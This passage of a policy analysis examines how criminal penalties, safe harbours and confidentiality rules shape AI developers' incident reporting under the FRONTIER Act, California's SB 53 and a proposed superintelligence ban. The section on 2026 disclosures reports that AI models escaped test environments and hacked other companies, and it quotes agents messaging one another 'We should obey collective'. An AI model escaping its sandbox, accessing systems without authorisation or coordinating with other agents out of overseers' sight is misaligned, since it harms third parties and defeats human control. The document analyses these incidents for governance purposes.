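| A crime only after an order to stop | D knows exactly when continuing becomes criminal | The model runs until an official acts |

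Protecting individuals from prosecution would most directly help when an executive won't sign the report. In cartel cases, when a company qualifies for leniency by reporting before an investigation has begun, the Justice Department already extends protection to current directors and employees who admit their part and cooperate. An AI law could copy this, but it would need to exclude anyone who launched the model knowing it was dangerous or who lied about it. Otherwise the person most responsible for the defect would have the strongest reason to file the report, and would escape punishment by doing so. The exclusion should be narrow, because an engineer who had vague doubts before launch might otherwise worry that it applied to her.

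Limiting how prosecutors can use the report makes an honest disclosure less likely to supply proof against D. These limits would help D most if its files were poor, because prosecutors can use good files to establish what D knew without the report. If D's files are good, a use limit alone probably wouldn't reassure an executive.

A safe way to shut down lets D stop committing the offence before it finishes the repair. If the defect affects one function that brings in 2% of D's $4.6 million in daily revenue, switching it off from day 60 to day 150 costs about $8.3 million. The $8 million repair brings the total to $16.3 million. That is less than the $21.6 million D would expect to pay if it stayed silent, so D reports if the regulator waives the penalty. If D had to switch off the whole model for those 90 days, it would lose $414 million in sales, and avoiding prosecution would not make up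 for that.

The law should also state that a shutdown is not an admission of guilt for the days before it. If D's lawyers feared that switching off the model on day 50 would look like a confession about days 1 to 49, they might advise D to leave it on. Some customers will need a few weeks to move to another service, and the regulator could extend D's protection to that period too. If D has published the model's weights, the law would have to define "continuing" as something D controls, such as keeping the download page open, because otherwise D could never stop committing the crime.

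The FRONTIER Act follows the fourth approach, since its only criminal penalty is for defying an emergency order. D could miss every deadline in its repair plan without anyone going to prison, although the daily fines would continue. The executive would know from the order what she had to do to stay within the law. R's executives would be in the same position if the government found their defect. But officials might be slow to issue the order. A legislature could reduce the delay by requiring the regulator to decide by day 60 whether D must stop.

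That last approach, combined with cover for individuals, seems to protect candour best. D's staff could sign the report without confessing to a crime, and a developer that ignored a direct order would have little claim to sympathy. This approach would do less to deter reckless launches, so most of that deterrence would have to come from fines and required testing.

### Twenty years in prison under a federal ban

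Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, took a very different approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The sponsors' release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set rules.

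*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, lists the penalties for violating or circumventing the ban or the pause, or attempting to. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces it to dissolve. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals acting outside a company, who "recklessly" violate the law.

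Recklessness usually means knowingly disregarding a serious risk. This protects a developer that had no warning of what its model could do, but it also means that reading a test result that reveals such a risk can increase a person's criminal exposure.

The bill's list of banned traits increases that danger. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Suppose D's employee finds on day 0 that the model deceives its testers. D may then have a model that is illegal to deploy, and if the executive in charge keeps it running while engineers confirm the result, she is disregarding a known risk. A company that never tested for deception could argue that its managers were unaware of the risk.

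This could happen often. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, the people most exposed would include executives at companies that had carefully documented those traits.

The sponsors' summary mentions no defence for a developer that discovers a banned capability and reports it. Under the bill, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order companies to disconnect systems from the internet, modify them or make them inoperative. The bill therefore has a process for repair, but going by the summary, a developer that used it might still risk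 prosecution. An added clause could protect anyone who suspends a system and reports it within a few days of finding a banned capability.

The sponsors might reply that the bill is meant to stop companies from building such systems at all. They compare its prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If a system could disempower humanity, an honest report after someone has built it may come too late, and a legislature could reasonably accept less candour in return for fewer attempts to build one. This argument is strong when applied to superintelligence itself but much weaker for the precursor traits, because the aim there is to find the danger early, and the developer's own testers are the people most likely to find it.

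The bill is unlikely to become law soon. It was still in committee in November, and Forkast, a trade news site, describes it as more of a legislative marker than a near-term threat. Lawyers may still use it to judge how Congress could treat developers after a serious accident.

### What followed the disclosures of 2026

The sponsors built part of their case on what AI companies had disclosed about themselves. MeriTalk describes three sets of disclosures:

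- OpenAI disclosed in late July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face. It later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other publicly available services.
- Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from outside evaluators' test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.
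- Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test set-up gave the model internet access.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office stated in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the three companies had "all acknowledged" their AI escaping human control and hacking into other companies' systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the announcement mentioned the Hugging Face attack. The same month, ten House members from both parties cited escapes by AI agents when they urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

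Three companies admitted failures, and within about six weeks two members of Congress were citing the admissions as grounds for prison terms. A developer's lawyer could easily read this as a warning. But the timing does not prove that the reaction deterred anyone from reporting, or even that the disclosures caused the bill.

Politicians would have learned of the best-known incident anyway. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face made it public. Sanders had already introduced a bill in June to tax the stock of the largest AI companies, so he might have proposed a ban without the disclosures, though they certainly gave him better examples.

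The bill would also apply to every developer, including those that had disclosed nothing. If D reports an incident and Congress responds with a law for the whole industry, D is no worse off under that law than R is. But D alone bears the bad publicity, so it still has some reason to regret reporting. Regulators can also spread their attention across the industry. Forkast reports that the EU has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, many more than the three in Sanders's announcement. It doesn't link the requests to the companies' disclosures.

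Some developers may have wanted a political response. The Los Angeles Times lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among those calling for more government oversight. They presumably were not calling for 20-year sentences, but a company that wants regulation has less to fear from a disclosure that prompts Congress to legislate.

The more likely effect is on what companies put in their reports. In its announcement, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office quoted messages that investigators found OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". It also quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and said that none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. A cautious lawyer who saw this might let D report its next incident but cut the model's words, and might also make the promises in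 D's safety framework vaguer. Engineers at other companies would then lose the details they most need to check their own models. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing reports over time. If companies' accounts became shorter and vaguer while outsiders kept finding serious incidents at the same rate, that would be much better evidence of deterrence than the order of events in 2026.

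## Who may use the report, and for what

D's lawyers can't decide what to put in the report until they know who will read it. The regulator that receives it can promise to be lenient, but it can't make that promise for prosecutors, other governments, customers or investors, some of whom could cost D more than the regulator's fine.

### Where the report goes

Suppose D briefly loses control of its model on day 0 and nobody is hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, D would have to report this to the Under Secretary for AI Security by day 3 through a confidential channel. The Under Secretary could show the report only to staff with a specific need to know. The U.S. House text gives the power to bring penalty cases to the US Attorney General and to any state attorney general who opts in to receive the reports, not to the Under Secretary. So even if D convinced the Under Secretary that it deserved leniency,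 Ohio's attorney general could still sue if Ohio had opted in.

States that opt in would also receive the summaries of internal risks that large developers file, usually every three months. If a report showed that D had broken its own framework, each of those states could sue for up to $1 million a day. A pending federal case would block new state cases over the same violations and pause existing ones. But states could still sue if the federal government decided not to, and a paused state case would resume if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. D would therefore want any federal settlement to be entered as a court judgment, because a letter from the Justice Department would leave the states free to sue.

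Even if each state is unlikely to sue, the chance that at least one does can be substantial. If 20 states opt in and each has an independent 2% chance of suing over a given report, that chance is about 33%. State officials also change, so an informal assurance from one of them might not last until D finishes its repair. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats gained the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas that month.

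The table lists other people who could use the report, or the facts in it.

| Who | How they could learn of the defect | What governs their response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police and prosecutors | From D itself, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Criminal law and the prosecutor's own judgement |
| The EU's AI Office | From a separate report that D may have to file there | The AI Act |
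| Customers who sue | By asking a court to make D hand over its copy | Court rules on documents and evidence |
| Investors | From a lawsuit, the press or D's own announcements | Securities law |
| The press | From a victim, an employee or a leaked copy | Mostly the editor's judgement |

The FRONTIER Act's confidentiality duty covers only reports made through the Under Secretary's channel, so it would not apply to the most urgent reports, which are the 24-hour reports to law enforcement.

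### Four limits on use

A legislature can limit the use of a report in four main ways. It can require officials to keep the report confidential, or exempt it from public-records laws, which let journalists and others request government documents. It can also bar the report as evidence against D, or bar any evidence the government found because of the report.

These limits vary greatly in strength. In the earlier example, investigators who looked into D had an 80% chance of proving from its files what it had known. If D stayed silent, the overall chance of proof was 16%. The last column shows how that overall chance changes if D reports under each limit and prosecutors can read the report.

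| Limit | What it leaves open | Chance that the government can prove what D knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality | Use by any official with access, and demands for D's own copy | Nearly 100% |
| Public-records exemption | Sharing between agencies, and court orders | Nearly 100% |
| Bar on the report as evidence | Test logs and witnesses that the report leads to | 80% |
| Bar on derived evidence as well | Proof from an independent source | 16%, if the bar works perfectly |

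If there is no bar on using the report, reporting adds about 84 percentage points to D's risk. Barring only its use as evidence removes about 20 of those points, because prosecutors can still use the report to find other evidence. They can ask D for the test log from day 0 and question the employee who ran the test.

Barring derived evidence solves that problem but leads to disputes about where each piece of evidence came from. Suppose D reports on day 3, an employee complains to the state attorney general on day 5, and by day 60 a prosecutor has the test log. D claims that the report led the prosecutor to the log, and the prosecutor says the employee's complaint did. Whenever a report arrives, the regulator could prevent some of these disputes by sealing a dated file of what the government already knows and recording who reads the report afterwards.

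A dishonest developer could also exploit this bar by attaching all its documents about a model to its report, then claiming that any later case depended on them. A legislature could respond by protecting only D's written account and letting prosecutors use records that D had to keep anyway. But those records may include the test log that worried D.

Customers are a harder case, because barring them from using the report against D could deprive an injured person of the best account of what went wrong. The law could keep the report out of court but let customers obtain the test logs and question D's engineers. It would then need to require D to preserve those logs. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give some protection of this kind to verifiers, but not to D. People suing a verifier could not demand its documents until the verifier had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

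### What California and the federal bill protect

California's SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, according to *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The state attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services, which collects the reports, may still share any of them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The law directs state agencies to consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity. The briefing mentions no bar on using the reports as evidence. The exemption covers only California's records law, so federal records law would govern a copy held by the federal government.

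D's report might not qualify for the exemption. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If an attack on another company is not a critical safety incident, D's discovery on day 0 that its model breaks a requirement is very unlikely to be one. D's lawyers would want the state to confirm in writing that a voluntary report about a lesser defect would stay confidential.

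The attorney general may also hear about the defect from an employee whom SB 53 protects from retaliation. The employee's complaint would be an independent source, so even the strictest limit on D's report would not keep the facts out of court. Amendments removed contractors from these whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The FRONTIER Act's public-records exemption covers the verifier's assessment reports and their supporting material but, oddly, not the incident reports that D files itself. To keep those confidential, D would have to rely on the Under Secretary's duty to guard them and on any general exemptions in federal records law. The bill does not bar the use of either kind of report as evidence. It also leaves open whether a state attorney general must release a copy under that state's own records law. The Under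 Secretary may write rules for sending reports to the states securely, but those rules would not settle what happens to the reports after they arrive.

The terms may soon change. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. D might therefore have to report the same incident to several governments with different confidentiality terms, and in practice the weakest terms would determine how much stayed secret.

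Congress may also want to see the reports. Lau and colleagues write that Democrats will control both chambers from January, and that they and outside groups have signalled that their oversight will cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Even if a law made the Under Secretary protect D's report, a congressional committee could still ask D for a copy.

### Reporting to an agency that can't punish

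Aviation has a way to reduce the fear of reporting without relying entirely on the regulator's restraint. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Bommasani and colleagues describe the reports as confidential and note that aviation incident reporting includes limited immunity from enforcement, so that people can raise safety problems without fear of punishment.

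The regulator can therefore learn from a mistake even when another agency takes the report. A version of this arrangement for AI might send D's report to a technical body with no power to impose fines. That body could remove D's name, work out whether other models were likely to have the same flaw, and describe the flaw to the regulator.

An anonymous channel would suit early doubts better than confirmed defects. Suppose an engineer sees a model deceive a tester once and can't reproduce the result. The company has nothing to repair yet, but other developers may have seen the same thing, and a neutral body could put the cases together. Once a defect is confirmed, the regulator has to know who the developer is before it can waive the penalty, and somebody has to check the repair on day 60. A legislature could offer both channels and let a developer move from one to the other after confirming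 the defect. It would need to count the time from the first report, or the developer could leave a serious defect in the anonymous channel for months.

The two American AI texts keep the recipient of reports less separate from the people who bring cases. In California, the Office of Emergency Services collects the reports, but the attorney general is allowed to share them and so evidently has access. The FRONTIER Act would send reports directly to attorneys general who opt in.

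Removing names also protects people better in aviation than it would in AI. A report about a missed instruction on approach to an airport could have come from any of thousands of pilots. If five companies make the most capable models and only one sells a model that can operate a customer's computer, a report about a failure in that function identifies the company without naming it.

Data from a voluntary channel are also easy to misread. Suppose developers have 100 serious failures in one year and report 10 of them. The next year they have 80 failures and, because they now trust the channel, report 20. Reports have doubled even though failures have fallen. Reports could also fall while failures rose, if a prosecution scared developers out of reporting. To tell whether a channel was making models safer, researchers would need a measure that did not depend on developers' willingness to report,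 such as the number of failures found by testers who chose models at random.

### Who needs a warning

D is more willing to report if the regulator keeps the report secret. Suppose publicity would cost D $20 million in lost customers and extra lawsuits. With the earlier penalty of $100 million, repair cost of $8 million and 20% chance of detection, silence would now cost D $25.6 million on average. If the regulator published D's report at once, reporting would cost at least $28 million for publicity and repair, so D would stay silent even with no penalty. If publishing after the repair halved the cost of publicity, reporting would cost $18 million before any penalty, and D would accept a penalty of up to $7.6 million.

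But a secret report doesn't help a customer who relies on the faulty model or a competitor with the same flaw. On the earlier figures, D's report was worth $41.6 million to the public because it made D's repair certain. Suppose each of four competitors has a 25% chance of having the same flaw, with the same costs and the same chance of being caught. On average, one of them has the flaw, so warning them all would be worth about another $41.6 million if they acted on it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers share incidents with a broad audience routinely instead of case by case.

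The regulator can often warn people without publishing the report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the information by recipient. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all see information about risks, near misses and safeguards, but only governments would see commercially sensitive details, such as how a developer trains its models. A competitor could then learn that D's model had escaped its controls, and how, without learning D's training methods.

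In practice, D would find it difficult to separate the two kinds of information. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for making a model safe can also help make it capable. If D plans to repair its model by retraining it in a new way, its competitors would learn most from the details that D most wants to keep secret.

The proposal gives developers a reason to join by sharing information only with those that contribute. This stops a company from collecting warnings while hiding its own failures. But the customers of a company that stays out don't benefit from the warnings, though they may need them most. Some companies might prefer to stay out, because a warning about D's flaw would give them reason to suspect that their own models had it, and could start a reporting clock. For serious flaws, the regulator should probably send the warning to every developer, including those that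 haven't contributed.

Customers need less detail than developers. D could tell a hospital which function not to use and when to expect a fix, without revealing the prompt that causes the failure. If the hospital told a journalist, D would get some of the publicity it had hoped to avoid, but an attacker would learn little. A safe harbour that kept even this notice secret would be hard to justify to a patient hurt while D was fixing the fault.

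### Publishing later or without names

The California Legislature states in *California SB 53* (2025) that it intends "to create more transparency", but the public mostly sees what developers plan to do and what they found before releasing a model. Reports of what later went wrong go to the state in confidence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that amendments also removed developers' risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosures, so that the state receives confidential summaries instead.

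California partly addresses this by requiring annual summaries. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing anonymised reports on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must begin publishing summaries of whistleblower reports. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar annual report to Congress and the President, starting by January 2028. The Under Secretary would have to present the incidents in combined form, remove names, and leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret, a safeguard or public safety.

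These summaries can show whether incidents are becoming more common, although the trend is affected by bias in what developers report. They come too late to warn other developers. If D filed a report in February, its competitors might read about the flaw the following January, about six months after D had finished a 150-day retraining. If the office received only two reports in a year, it might have to choose between a summary too vague to be useful and one that identified D.

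An anonymous total also can't show whether the regulator was too lenient. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governance arrangements, has separate criteria for sharing incident information and for publishing official records of how an agency received or handled specific incidents. A yearly total would probably not meet the second criterion. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law under which the government trusts developers to disclose evidence but has the power to verify their claims. If the reports and the government's response are both secret, the public has to trust the government as well as the developers.

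The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act have the same weakness. The Secretary of Commerce would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and send Congress a copy of every order within three days. But the Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order that lapsed. If D received a notice, cured the danger and avoided an order, the bill would not expressly require anyone to tell Congress or the public that the danger had existed.

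Naming D after a delay would hold both D and the regulator to account better than an anonymous summary would. The law could require the regulator to publish D's name, the kind of failure and any waived penalty on day 180 or 30 days after the repair, whichever comes first. For a 150-day retraining, both dates are day 180. For a 300-day repair, the regulator would publish these basic facts on day 180 but withhold the technical details until D had finished. Without the day-180 limit, D could delay publication by working slowly.

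D might try to redact the most embarrassing parts of the report. The FRONTIER Act lets a very large developer redact trade secrets and its "risk-prevention mechanisms" when it publishes an assessment report, and D could argue that this phrase covers the safeguard that failed. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad and would get a decision within 30 days, but the bill doesn't give customers or journalists that right.

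Some files will have to stay secret for longer, but someone outside the agency can still read them. The FRONTIER Act would already require Congress's auditors to report every year on the market for verifiers. Congress could also ask them to examine a sample of cases where the government waived or reduced a penalty, compare how it treated different developers, and publish their findings without the technical details.
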